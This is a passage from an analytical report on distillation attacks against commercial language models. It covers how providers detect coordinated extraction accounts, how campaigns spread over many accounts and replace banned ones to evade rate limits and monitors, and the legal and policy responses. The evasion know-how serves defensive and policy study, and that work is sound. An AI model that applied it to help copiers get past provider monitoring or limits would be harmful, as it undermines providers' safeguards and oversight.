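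A cap on each researcher's queries doesn't settle how many transcripts they may publish, and publishing more makes the research more open but the model less protected. If 50 teams stay within their caps and each publishes 2,000 full transcripts, anyone can download all 100,000. A controlled research environment could track the total number of transcripts released across all projects.

### Measuring what a group has learned

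The idea of counting what several users have learned together is older than chatbots. Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues (2017), in *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm*, designed a monitor for decision trees, simple models that classify something by asking a series of questions about it. The monitor takes the answers a user has received and trains its own tree $T_u$ on them, as a copier would. It then measures how well that tree sorts a set of labelled examples $S$:

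$$IG(T_u)=H(S)-\sum_{l}\frac{|S_l|}{|S|}\,H(S_l)$$

$H$ is the entropy, a measure of how mixed the labels are, and $S_l$ is the group of examples that the tree sends to its endpoint $l$. A good tree puts examples with the same label together, so little entropy remains and the gain is high. Dividing this gain by the gain of the provider's own tree gives the share of the model the user has learned.

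Suppose the provider's tree gains 1.0 bit, and trees trained on the answers of two users gain 0.4 and 0.5. Neither user alone would set off an alarm at 80%, but the pair would if a tree trained on both sets of answers gains 0.9 bits. Checking every group is impossible, since 1,000 users can form about $2.6\times10^{23}$ groups of ten. Kesarwani and colleagues therefore build the group one user at a time, always adding the user whose answers increase the gain most. This takes about 10,000 trees, which is practical because each tree is small.

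The method doesn't transfer well to a commercial language model. Training a student model for each candidate group would cost far too much. Even with faster computers, the method wouldn't show whether the customers in a group are working together, which is what the provider needs to know. A popular model has so many customers that thousands of them, chosen at random, will jointly hold enough answers to train a good student.

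### Finding accounts that work together

Several later detectors examined one account at a time. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) points out that two of them, PRADA and SEAT, assume that an attacker runs the whole extraction from one account. The paper instead tests windows of mixed traffic from many users, where ordinary requests may dilute the attacker's.

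*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) tests whether cooperating accounts can be detected from their prompts alone. The experiments hid 50 simulated copying accounts among real WildChat users, with each sending no more prompts than a typical user. A detector that looked for groups of accounts whose combined topics were unusual caught simple campaigns in 86–100% of weeks, with about 2% false alarms. Monitors that judged each account separately caught almost none. Less obvious campaigns often escaped, but those that evaded every detector improved a small student model at most 42% as much as an easily detected campaign did.

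Honest users also send similar queries from different accounts, as when students have the same homework or a company sends templated prompts from several accounts. When Khilar simulated groups of 3 or 10 accounts running a standard mathematics benchmark, the detector raised an alarm in about 80% of weeks, as often as it did for distillation.

A short argument shows why better software can't fully solve this. Suppose that in a fraction $\pi$ of weeks an honest group behaves exactly like a copying campaign. A detector that catches the campaign with probability $D$ will also flag that group with probability $D$, so its false-alarm rate $\alpha$ is at least $\pi D$, and

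$$D\le\frac{\alpha}{\pi}$$

If such a group appears in half of all weeks and the provider tolerates false alarms in 1% of weeks, the detector can catch the campaign at most 2% of the time. To do better, the provider needs evidence beyond the prompts, such as payment details or a researcher's stated plans.

Detection is also harder when copying accounts are a small share of the total. The 50 copying accounts made up at least 14% of the accounts in the main experiments. At 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that was both sensitive and reliable enough to use. Alibaba's 25,000 accounts would be 0.25% of the accounts on a service with ten million. These results come from chat users, and API traffic might be easier or harder to sort, but a provider shouldn't expect to find most campaigns by searching all its customers' prompts.

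Detection works much better once the provider already knows some of the accounts. Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, used only the times at which requests arrived and answers finished. If eight copies of a program share 40 accounts and each waits for one answer before sending the next request, no more than eight accounts are ever busy, and the number stays unusually steady. Forty unrelated users would be busy at random, so their total would rise and fall much more. The comparison is

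$$R=\frac{\operatorname{Var}\left(\sum_i X_i\right)}{\sum_i \operatorname{Var}(X_i)}$$

where $X_i$ is the number of requests that account $i$ has running at a given moment. Independent accounts give an $R$ of about 1, while accounts that take turns give less.

A provider that knows a fifth of a campaign's accounts could use timing to rank the others within 20 minutes. In tests with up to about 3,000 real accounts, a randomly chosen campaign account ranked above a randomly chosen unrelated one 92% to nearly 100% of the time for several common ways of sharing accounts. Even at 99%, an average of 1% of unrelated accounts would rank above a campaign account, which is 30 accounts out of 3,000 but 100,000 out of ten million. A provider would therefore need to narrow the search first. Some ways of sharing accounts also leave no trace in the timing.

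Timing also can't show why accounts share software. Khilar included a legitimate company that spread its work over ten accounts, and the company looked exactly like a campaign. A university laboratory that ran one queue of experiments through several accounts would look the same. Anthropic says it tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation instead of judging them one by one, and can ask for proof of identity when it sees signs of resale. For approved research, the provider could ask teams to register the accounts they use together. It could then add up their queries directly, and contact the researchers if it found an unregistered link between two projects.

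## What do account bans and terms of service achieve?

Account bans slow large copying campaigns and make them more expensive, but they can't take back text a copier has already saved. Terms of service give providers a clear right to close accounts, but much weaker grounds for suing. The terms put the most pressure on people who use their own names, including most researchers.

### What the terms forbid

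OpenAI tightened its usage policies on 20 November 2026. Customers may not use the company's models or their outputs to build an AI that would replace OpenAI's own, 日本時事新聞 reports. The rule covers writing training data or tasks, grading and ranking answers, and selecting data, so it restricts much more than training a model to imitate OpenAI's. It applies even to people who do this work for others and never train a model. The policies also explicitly forbid attempts to extract hidden reasoning, and resellers of direct access to the models now need OpenAI's approval.

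Anthropic's 2025 commercial terms barred customers from using Claude to build a competing product or service, including by training competing AI models. Google's 2025 terms for the Gemini API barred developing models that compete with the service, and separately barred attempts to extract or replicate the underlying model. Neither set of terms made an exception for universities. OpenAI's business terms of that period had a narrow exception that let customers train classifiers on its outputs if they didn't distribute the classifiers.

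Whether the terms forbid a project depends largely on what counts as competing. The physics group in the first section would publish a small model that is good at one subject, which seems unlikely to take customers from OpenAI. A general chatbot like Vicuna is a more obvious rival. NovaSky's reasoning model falls between the two, and the team used GPT-4o-mini to tidy its training data, a use listed in OpenAI's new policies. Researchers can't settle such cases by reading the terms, and in practice the provider decides.

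Whether a researcher breaks the terms also depends more on what they use the outputs for than on what they send. Suppose a laboratory has a closed model grade 16,000 answers from an open model. Reporting the grades in a paper's table is ordinary evaluation, but later using them as rewards to train a general assistant probably breaks OpenAI's rule, even though the provider sees identical requests in both cases.

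These clauses restrict how customers may use a model's answers, so a customer can breach them with only a thousand answers. A query cap limits the number of answers regardless of their use, which is one reason for a provider to want both.

### Who has faced enforcement

Clauses against building competing models are several years old, and academics and open-model developers in the US used to worry about them a lot. Lambert, writing in Interconnects in February 2026, recalls that the worry died down in 2024 and says nobody had taken action against any smaller model builder. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) found more generally that people broke such terms openly and often, and that developers had suspended some accounts but had not sued for damages or an injunction.

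Large competitors have had more trouble. Around the time of DeepSeek's rise, OpenAI said it and Microsoft had been banning accounts they suspected of distillation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI suddenly thinks intellectual property theft is not cool, actually*. In August 2025, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to the Claude API. WIRED reported that OpenAI had connected Claude to internal tools and was comparing it with OpenAI's models on coding, writing and safety. Anthropic said OpenAI's technical staff had broken its terms by using its coding tools before GPT-5's launch. OpenAI replied that testing rivals' models is standard in the industry, and Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

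That dispute shows how a ban works against a customer with a reputation to protect, since OpenAI couldn't easily open 20,000 fake accounts and carry on. It also shows how hard it is to distinguish evaluation, which Anthropic was willing to permit, from using the results to build a competitor, because OpenAI would presumably have wanted the same coding scores for either purpose.

Bans are easier to justify under the rules for the Chinese companies accused in 2026. Anthropic doesn't sell commercial access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so it can close their accounts without proving that anyone trained a model on Claude's answers.

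### Finding a campaign

A provider can rarely identify distillation from a single prompt. Anthropic gives the example of a request that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete, transparent reasoning. Any business might send such a request, but Anthropic became suspicious when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

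A little probability shows why the group gives so much more away. Let $C$ mean that a set of accounts is a copying campaign and $H$ that it is honest. If the requests $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are independent once we know which is true, then

$$\frac{P(C\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)}{P(H\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)}=\frac{P(C)}{P(H)}\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(x_i\mid C)}{P(x_i\mid H)}$$

Suppose the odds of a distillation campaign start at 1 to 1,000, and a campaign is 1.2 times as likely as honest users to send each request the provider sees. After one request the odds are 1 to 833, which is too low for any sensible provider to act on. After 50 requests they are about 9 to 1 in favour of a campaign.

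Real requests are not independent, though. When a company runs one template over 10,000 invoices, the provider learns almost nothing new after the first few requests. Anthropic lists the hallmarks of an attack as huge volume in a few areas, repetitive structure, and the content most valuable for training. A large mathematics evaluation also has all three. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that every distillation method it describes has benign uses too, including asking a model to criticise someone's reasoning or explain how it graded an answer.

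Providers need other evidence to tell these cases apart. CNAS lists account age, billing address and payment method among the signs of identity. A provider can check whether a connection comes from a home or an office and whether its location matches the registered address. It can also look over time for templates shared between accounts and a sudden move to each new model. None of these signs is conclusive alone either. For example, forty doctoral students may share one campus network and one departmental credit card, and all may try a new model on the day it comes out.

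### What OpenAI's ban figures measure

OpenAI detected several unauthorised distillation campaigns on its platform in 2026. It acted against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, and the pace rose considerably over the summer, according to webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026). 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026) adds that the company removes whole networks of linked accounts together. This makes sense because an operator could otherwise shift the work to the accounts still open.

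These ban counts measure enforcement effort better than success. If a copier replaces every account it loses, banning accounts faster raises the count without necessarily reducing how much the copier collects. A rise over the summer could mean that detection improved, copying increased, or accounts became cheaper and operators were more willing to lose them.

Bans are also reported without an error rate. Anthropic's figure of under 0.1%, discussed earlier, covers wrongly blocked requests, and losing one request does much less harm than losing an account. If 1% of 10,000 weekly bans were mistaken, 100 honest users would lose access every week. When a provider bans by network, a mistake about one account in a laboratory can spread to everyone linked to it. Without figures on how many banned users appeal and win, outsiders can't tell whether wrongful bans are a rare nuisance or a serious problem.

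### How much a copier has by the time of a ban

The July 2026 campaign against OpenAI has the clearest dates. According to Johnson, it ran from 1 July until the company stopped it on 28 July. Four weeks is quick for an investigation but slow compared with copying. At its spring rate of 640,000 exchanges a day, Alibaba's campaign against Claude would have made about 17 million in that time. It would have reached 1,000 exchanges in a little over two minutes and 100,000, the low estimate for broad copying, in under four hours.

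No realistic account ban can protect a narrow skill that can be copied from a thousand answers. Bans can help prevent broad copying, but only if they come within hours or days.

Companies may notice a campaign early and still not stop it quickly. According to Just Security, Microsoft's researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in 2024. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025.

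Replacement accounts matter as well. Just Security says that operators replace banned accounts within hours, a figure that Anthropic's own report doesn't give. If an account lasts $L$ hours and its replacement takes $d$ hours, the copier's slot is in use for a fraction

$$f=\frac{L}{L+d}$$

of the time. With a replacement delay of six hours, accounts that last two weeks run 98% of the time, and bans cost the copier almost nothing. Accounts that last two hours run 25% of the time. The copier could then keep four times as many slots going, but that takes money and leaves more traces to link. Resellers already treat the cost of bans as an ordinary business expense, so providers gain more from finding accounts sooner than from closing more of them late.

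The MiniMax case is the best example of early detection, since Anthropic found the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. But the campaign involved more than 13 million exchanges, and Anthropic doesn't say how many came before it noticed. If the exchanges came at a steady pace, Anthropic would have had to ban the accounts in the first thirteenth of the campaign to keep the total to a million. MiniMax still launched its model. Anthropic describes the benefit to itself as visibility into a campaign's whole life cycle, from data collection to launch, and doesn't say that MiniMax's model ended up weaker.

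What a provider learns this way can still be more useful than the bans. After the July campaign, OpenAI tightened its sign-up controls, expanded its network monitoring and fixed the bug that let users move encrypted reasoning into a new conversation. The fix stops every account opened afterwards from using the same method, while closing 15,000 accounts affects only those accounts.

### The legal position in the United States

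A provider can close an account without going to court, because the contract allows it. Recovering damages is harder, since the provider has to find the person behind a false name, show that the breach caused a loss, and collect the money, possibly in China.

Copyright gives a model's developer little help. American courts require a human author, so text that a model writes from a prompt generally has no copyright, and OpenAI's terms assign any rights that do exist to the user. Henderson and Lemley argue that this also weakens the contract claim, because a promise not to copy unprotected text works much like a private copyright, and federal copyright law may override state contract law when the two overlap. A federal judge in California reasoned similarly in 2024 when he dismissed claims by X, the social network, against a company that had copied public posts. But in *ProCD v. Zeidenberg*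 (1996), the Seventh Circuit enforced a software licence that restricted the use of telephone listings nobody could copyright. Whether copyright law overrides contract terms that restrict the use of model outputs remains an open question.

Liability under computer-misuse law depends on how the person copying the model gained access. The main US federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes access without authorisation and access that exceeds it. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person who may lawfully reach certain information doesn't break that law merely by using the information for a forbidden purpose. A researcher who pays for an account and then trains a model on the answers has therefore probably breached a contract but not committed a computer crime. If the researcher used fake or stolen credentials, however, CNAS thinks this may be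 wire fraud as well as a violation of the Act.

Even a strong legal case can be hard to enforce when the defendants are abroad. In December 2024, Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold stolen access to OpenAI models for making deepfake images. The defendants it named were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom.

The federal government has mostly acted through statements and threats so far. In a memorandum of 23 April 2026, known as NSTM-4, the White House accused foreign entities of using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts to evade detection" (quoted by ASIS International). It promised to share information with American companies and to hold those entities accountable, but a memorandum can't create a crime or give a company new grounds to sue. In July, Trump officials threatened to sanction Chinese companies, according to Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation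 is a technical problem* (2026). China's commerce ministry rejected the accusations on 9 September as lacking any factual or legal basis and called distillation a neutral and widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, H.R. 8283, would direct the US government to identify, punish and deter distillation campaigns. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill unanimously on 22 April 2026, but it was still a proposal when CNAS published its report in June. In November OpenAI was still calling for legislation to let the government identify and sanction foreign actors who extract capabilities, which suggests that no such law was yet in place. If the bill hasn't become law when this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

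The bill's supporters are concerned about a gap in existing export controls. The Commerce Department can put a foreign company on its Entity List, which restricts what Americans may export to that company. But the department doesn't count API answers as a controlled item, so a listing might not oblige OpenAI or Anthropic to refuse the company's requests. CNAS wants the president to close the gap with an emergency order barring American providers from serving designated companies.

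Some people doubt that law is the right tool. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters in July that technology could also solve the problem, even as his company was asking the government for help. Lambert thinks it is nearly impossible to fully prevent distillation done through scattered accounts, and that restricting chip sales would have far more effect. He thinks a company that sees distillation as an extreme risk could limit its best models to its own products, but that no leading laboratory is likely to give up its API soon.

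### Sharing evidence between companies

A copier banned by one provider can move to another, so companies benefit from sharing what they find. OpenAI says it shares technical signs of these campaigns with other model providers. It also passed details of the July campaign to groups including the Frontier Model Forum, and warned them that other companies' models had the same vulnerability. According to CNAS, the forum had already begun to help its members share such information, but as of June 2026 neither xAI nor routing services such as OpenRouter had joined.

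Doubts about competition and privacy law still slow the sharing of records between providers. CNAS considers the competition concern manageable, because the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information shouldn't raise antitrust concerns, and they could say the same about distillation. The privacy question is harder because the Stored Communications Act restricts what a provider may disclose about its customers. The Act has an exception for protecting the provider's own rights or property, but it is unclear how far that exception applies when a whole industry pools its records.

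CNAS suggests exchanging hashes, short codes computed from a prompt or an account detail, so that two companies can find a match without revealing the original. Platforms already do this with terrorist images and videos. But an ordinary hash changes completely if one letter changes, so it would miss the reworded prompts that Anthropic describes. Hashes of payment cards or email addresses, or hashes designed to give similar texts similar codes, would probably work better.

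When providers share evidence, a mistaken ban can be more harmful to researchers. A laboratory wrongly banned by one provider can finish its study with another's model. If providers act on each other's warnings, the laboratory may lose access to several at once, and it will have trouble appealing a decision that began at a company where it never had an account.

### The case for a safe harbour

Broad terms can discourage research even when nobody enforces them. A doctoral student has to consider how a ban would affect their thesis, and a university's lawyers may read the terms more strictly than the provider does. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues reported that some researchers feared suspension or legal action for testing models in good faith. They proposed that companies promise not to sue researchers who follow agreed rules for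 reporting what they find, or suspend their accounts. Universities or another independent body could vet applicants so that companies wouldn't choose who evaluates them. More than 300 people signed an open letter supporting the proposal.

That proposal covers evaluation and attempts to provoke harmful behaviour, but it doesn't clearly cover training a student model on the answers, which some research requires. Javaheri and colleagues had to distil closed models' outputs to find that summaries protect less than expected. A safe harbour for work like theirs would need further conditions, such as registering the accounts in advance, keeping the trained weights private, and telling the provider the results before publication, as Javaheri and colleagues did.

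Providers say they want to avoid harming this kind of work. The Frontier Model Forum describes the challenge as addressing the security problem "without impeding legitimate research and development activities", and Anthropic says it is designing its countermeasures so that legitimate customers don't notice them. OpenAI trains its models to keep answering ordinary requests for an explanation. But a researcher whose account is suspended can't use a general intention to contest the decision.

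The providers' best argument against simply promising not to suspend researchers' accounts is that impostors would exploit the promise. Anthropic has already had to tighten its checks on educational and security research accounts, and an account that nobody may suspend would be worth a lot on the black market. Independent vetting partly addresses this problem, since the university would be putting its own access at risk. Vetting would not help if someone stole an approved researcher's password, so the protection should let a provider briefly pause an account while it contacts the owner. Toner told senators that AI companies face this trade-off with misuse in general, because checks that stop abusers also make products harder to use.

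New laws could ban different conduct from the companies' terms. CNAS defines adversarial distillation as unauthorised extraction at scale for a foreign adversary or for anyone under its jurisdiction, partly to shield legitimate research. That definition would exclude an American student who breaks a provider's terms, but it could include a student in Shanghai who reaches Claude through a reseller, as many published researchers seem to have done, if the student trained a model on enough of the answers.

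## Have rate limits slowed the transfer of capabilities?

There is no clear public evidence that rate limits have slowed the transfer of capabilities between models. Under the limits that OpenAI and Anthropic publish, one account can collect enough answers to copy a narrow skill in minutes or hours. Collecting answers across a broad range of skills would take much longer under monthly spending limits, but someone copying a model can get around these by using more accounts.

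### What one account can collect

An account that sends requests without pause needs at least

$$t=\max\left(\frac{n}{R},\;\frac{nk}{L}\right)$$

minutes to collect $n$ exchanges of $k$ tokens each, where $R$ is its limit on requests per minute and $L$ is its limit on tokens per minute. Suppose each exchange has a short prompt and 10,000 output tokens, including the hidden reasoning that customers pay for. The account then always reaches the token limit before the request limit.

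For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI allows 1 million tokens a minute on its lowest paid tier and 40 million on its highest. Anthropic counts output tokens separately and allows 100,000 to 800,000 a minute for its Fable 5 series. The table uses the same limits for Fable 5.2, on the assumption that they apply, and leaves out the time a model takes to write each answer.

| Exchanges | Astra, lowest paid tier | Astra, highest tier | Fable 5.2, lowest standard tier | Fable 5.2, highest tier |
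|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 minutes | 15 seconds | 1.7 hours | 13 minutes |
| 17,000 | 2.8 hours | 4 minutes | 1.2 days | 3.5 hours |
| 1 million | 7 days | 4.2 hours | 69 days | 8.7 days |
| 16 million | 111 days | 2.8 days | 3 years | 139 days |

Most accounts would reach their spending limit before their rate limit. OpenAI charges $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic lists Claude Fable 5.2 at $40. Both companies let customers on the highest listed tier spend up to $200,000 a month.

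| Exchanges | Price, Astra | Price, Fable 5.2 | Monthly allowances needed on the highest tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $500 | $400 | 1 |
| 17,000 | $8,500 | $6,800 | 1 |
| 1 million | $500,000 | $400,000 | 3 for Astra, 2 for Fable |
| 16 million | $8 million | $6.4 million | 40 for Astra, 32 for Fable |

Under OpenAI's spending limit, the largest collection would take more than three years instead of less than three days. On the lowest tier, where both companies allow $500 of spending a month, an account could buy 1,000 of these exchanges a month from Astra or 1,250 from Fable 5.2. Anthropic's limit is looser than it looks, though, because the allowance resets on the first of each month. A copier who started a little over four days before the end of a month could use two allowances in a row and get a million exchanges from Fable 5.2 in nine days.

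Customers can get more tokens from the same allowance by using cheaper options. The $10 per million tokens assumed in earlier sections is the current output price of GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper OpenAI model. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists a half-price rate for batch processing, in which customers submit many requests together and wait for the answers. OpenAI also has half-price rates, and its *GPT-6 Astra* page says customers in the highest tier can have 15 billion tokens waiting in the batch queue. Only prompts count towards that limit, so at 500 tokens each, all 16 million prompts would fit in the queue at once.

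Agent sessions cost less per request because providers give a discount on text the model has already read. Anthropic also doesn't count this cached text toward its input token limit. In the first section's example, a session of 20 calls handled 1.05 million tokens, of which the teacher wrote 10,000. With caching, that session would cost about $1.60 at Fable 5.2's prices, and 16 million such calls would cost about $1.3 million.

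New Anthropic customers may start on an evaluation tier with lower limits, which the company describes as part of its fraud and abuse prevention. The limits rise automatically as the account builds a history. Customers can also request higher limits once they use at least half of their current allowance, so heavy use that might look suspicious also makes an account eligible to request an increase.

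These figures are all for one account. With 16,000 accounts on OpenAI's lowest paid tier, a copier could collect 16 million exchanges in a month without any account exceeding its limits. The campaigns that Anthropic reported in February used about 24,000 accounts.

### Anthropic's weekly limits

VentureBeat's *Anthropic throttles Claude rate limits, devs call foul* reported that Anthropic would add weekly limits for Claude subscribers from 28 August 2025, on top of the existing limits that reset every five hours. Subscribers on one of the most expensive plans could expect 24 to 40 hours a week of Claude Opus 4, then the company's largest model.

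Anthropic's main reason for the new limits was capacity. Some subscribers were running Claude Code around the clock, and in the announcement quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic described one who had consumed "tens of thousands in model usage on a $200 plan". If that means $20,000, the subscriber paid 1% of the ordinary price. Anthropic expected the limits to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers.

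Anthropic also mentioned account sharing and reselling, both of which can help someone copy a model, but it didn't mention distillation in the statements VentureBeat quoted. Anyone who reached the weekly limit could buy more usage at the standard API price, so the limits made heavy use more expensive without capping it.

Large-scale collection continued after the limits took effect, including Alibaba's campaign the following spring and summer. This doesn't prove the limits failed, because Alibaba might have collected even more without them, and Anthropic hasn't published how many of the accounts in that campaign were subscriptions.

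### How to tell whether a limit worked

A good test would need a provider to tighten one model's limits on a known date and leave its other defences alone. The provider could then compare how much known copiers collected from that model, $A$, with how much they collected from a model whose limits stayed the same, $B$:

$$E=\frac{A_{\text{after}}/A_{\text{before}}}{B_{\text{after}}/B_{\text{before}}}$$

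Suppose weekly collection from the restricted model falls from 2 million exchanges to 1 million, while collection from the other rises from 1 million to 1.2 million. Total collection falls by 27%, but $E$ is 0.42, which corresponds to a 58% reduction. $E$ overstates the reduction if some of the copiers switched to the other model. Copiers could also have moved to another company, so providers would have to pool their counts to be sure how much collection fell overall.

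Even if a rate limit reduced the amount of data copiers collected, the student model might not be much weaker. The OpenThoughts student got 91% of its improvement in science from a twelfth of the data. To show that a limit slowed the transfer of capabilities, researchers would also have to compare students trained on the data copiers could collect before and after the limit took effect.

No case described in this report meets either requirement. Anthropic said it responded to the February campaigns with better detection, shared intelligence, stricter checks on certain accounts and changes that make outputs less useful for training. It did not mention tighter rate limits. On the lowest standard tier, it allows 4,000 requests a minute for Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 1,000 for the older Opus 5.

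Rate limits may not explain why Anthropic found only one distillation case between December 2025 and August 2026 that involved the Fable models or the related Mythos models. The Fable models allow a quarter as many output tokens a minute as Opus 5.5 on the lowest standard tier, but any of several other factors could have discouraged copiers more. Fable 5 was new, cost twice as much as Opus 4.8, and was unavailable for a time. According to Finout, a software vendor's blog, Anthropic also gave it a classifier that sends suspected distillation requests to Opus 4.8.

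The drop in harvested reasoning that Anthropic reported in October has the same problem, because the company had changed several defences at once. One was a tighter usage limit for accounts that kept trying to extract reasoning. That limit may have helped, but it depends on detection because it applies only to accounts Anthropic has already caught. OpenAI stopped the July campaign with bans and then fixed the bug behind it. Wildeford and Bearman, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, likewise recommend slowing or blocking accounts whose prompts look like distillation, which is different from lowering everyone's limit.

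Account usage suggests that per-minute limits barely restricted the largest campaign. On Alibaba's busiest day, each account averaged about 0.6 exchanges a minute, based on figures in Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). If each exchange used 10,000 output tokens, the average account would have used 6,000 a minute. The lowest standard tier now allows 400,000 a minute for Opus 5.5, so Anthropic could cut that limit by 98% without slowing such an account.

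A low spending limit would have been more of an obstacle. At Opus 5.5's price of $20 per million output tokens, the same account would spend about $170 a day and reach a $500 limit in three days. Alibaba would have needed higher tiers or new accounts to continue, unless it was using subscriptions or a cloud platform, where other limits apply.

DeepSeek's use of many accounts is one sign that rate limits were at least a nuisance. Anthropic thought DeepSeek had spread its traffic over them partly to increase throughput, which would have been pointless if one account could send everything DeepSeek wanted. The other likely reasons were reliability and avoiding detection, so it isn't clear how much the limits mattered.

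### The dispute over how much distillation contributes

If a limit reduced collection, its effect would depend on how useful the outputs are to the companies collecting them, and people who follow Chinese AI closely disagree about that. CNAS infers that the benefit is large because well-funded, technically skilled firms in a fiercely competitive market have put a lot of effort into these campaigns. It thinks that would be "a remarkable strategic error" if the campaigns weren't helping them.

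This argument is weaker than it seems because collecting outputs is cheap. A rational company will spend $5 million on outputs if it expects them to be worth $6 million. At the prices above, the 16 million exchanges in the February report would cost between $1.3 million and $8 million, and less through a reseller, whereas CNAS puts the cost of a large training run at hundreds of millions. The spending would therefore make sense even if the outputs improved the final model only slightly. Wildeford and Bearman also call the cost trivial compared with the value extracted, but concede that the size of the benefit is "unclear and disputed".

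The companies' persistence is better evidence that the outputs were useful. DeepSeek's reported volume in July was about 80 times its February total, and it probably would not have collected so much more if the first batch had been useless. The companies also risked sanctions and losing access to American models, so they must have expected to gain more than the price of the tokens.

CNAS also cites statements from inside China. Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, said that "Chinese AI companies must break free from their reliance on shortcuts", and a former ByteDance engineer appeared to confirm that distillation is common. These statements support the claim that many companies distil, but they don't measure how much the companies gain from it. Anthropic says the Chinese laboratories' advances depend "in significant part" on American models, but it doesn't publish a measurement.

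Lambert doubts that the contribution is so large. In Interconnects he accepted that distillation can give a massive boost in an area where a company has no training pipeline, but he wouldn't call it a crucial factor in the Chinese laboratories' later training. Adding a teacher's outputs to an existing training recipe is itself a research problem, and sometimes it makes the student worse. He has since argued that reinforcement learning is making distillation less important.

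Some of his supporting points are questionable. He says DeepSeek and others collected very few samples for reinforcement learning, which fits the February figure for DeepSeek but not the July one. He also thinks companies can't afford to use a model like Fable as a grader during reinforcement learning. At Fable 5.2's price, grading 5 million attempts of 10,000 tokens each would cost $400,000 for the input, plus the cost of Fable's output. A large company could pay that, although the biggest training runs need many more grades. His other objection, that such graders are messy and wouldn't improve the student much, doesn't depend on price.

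Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that distillation lets a company approach the best models' broad abilities with several times less computing power, though probably not ten times less. Part of the evidence comes from the Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers. To match their scores without distillation, a developer would need several times as much pre-training compute for GPQA and hundreds of times as much or more for MATH, a set of competition problems.

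The 32-billion-parameter student scored 94.3% on MATH and 62.1% on GPQA, while the 1.5-billion-parameter student scored 83.9% and 33.8%. A company that chose only MATH would therefore greatly overstate the benefit, so Epoch AI looked for broader comparisons. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several tests with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training, so Epoch AI treats the sixfold saving as an upper bound.

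Epoch AI calls its conclusion a weak guess, but it may be the best estimate available. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. If distillation cut the computing a copier needs by a factor of three, a tenfold disadvantage would shrink to about 3.3-fold, a large benefit that would still leave the copier well behind.

### Could the laboratories do without it?

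Interconnected (not Lambert's Interconnects) argues that companies distil mainly because they lack good data. Its author visited most of the leading Chinese laboratories and found no equivalent of the American firms that pay engineers and consultants to write and check training data. One research team had tried Chinese data suppliers but gave up because the quality was poor.

CNAS takes the same gap as evidence that Chinese developers depend on distillation. Interconnected, by contrast, argues that losing access to American outputs would be a temporary setback, because supplying data is a low-margin business that is easy to enter, and Chinese firms would start supplying it if there were demand. The disagreement is about how long it would take to replace those outputs and how good the replacement would be. A year's delay could matter a great deal to a company trying to keep up with the frontier.

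Interconnected also expected laboratories inside large technology companies to need distillation less, since they can use data from the rest of the business. Anthropic has since attributed the largest distillation campaign it has identified to Alibaba. A company may distil a model because it is cheap, even if it doesn't need to, so the campaign doesn't prove that Alibaba depended on Claude. But it weakens the idea that companies with plenty of data won't be tempted to distil.

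### The gap between closed and open models

If distillation defences were working, one might expect open models to fall further behind. Using benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models. Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October 2026.

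Neither figure isolates the effect of distillation, because nobody knows how large the gap would have been without it. Moonshot's gap could be three months because distillation saved it nothing, or because distillation cut the gap from five months.

The gap also depends on many other things, including developers' computing power, their own research and how soon they release a finished model. Lambert thinks the Chinese laboratories' approach to benchmarks makes the gap look somewhat smaller than it is. Developers also train open models on one another's outputs, so a company that never queried Claude may have trained on the outputs of a model whose developer did.

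Comparing subjects doesn't solve the problem. Chinese models come closer to American ones on software repair than on the abstract puzzles of the ARC-AGI test. CNAS points out that software skills may be easier to distil, or that Chinese companies may put more effort into skills they can sell. The longer gap in cybersecurity is just as hard to interpret. American providers refuse many cybersecurity requests, which leaves copiers with less training text, but open-model developers may also have given the subject less attention.

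Raschka also found that the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The developers of Kimi and Ergo differ in much more than their access to Claude's answers, so Kimi's three-month lead over Ergo shouldn't be credited to distillation.

A successful defence would also take time to affect the gap. A developer might spend months training a model on outputs it had already collected, so the defences of autumn 2026 may not affect released models until 2027. By then, both sides will also have changed their chips and training methods.

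### Money, computing power and prompts

Per-minute limits can slow the copying of a model only if nothing else slows it more. For a large company, money probably isn't the main constraint. Lambert describes Chinese laboratories as having more funding than they can spend on chips, which makes paying for an API one of the few ways to get more computing done. For a small university group, however, $6,800 for 17,000 exchanges could be a large part of the budget.

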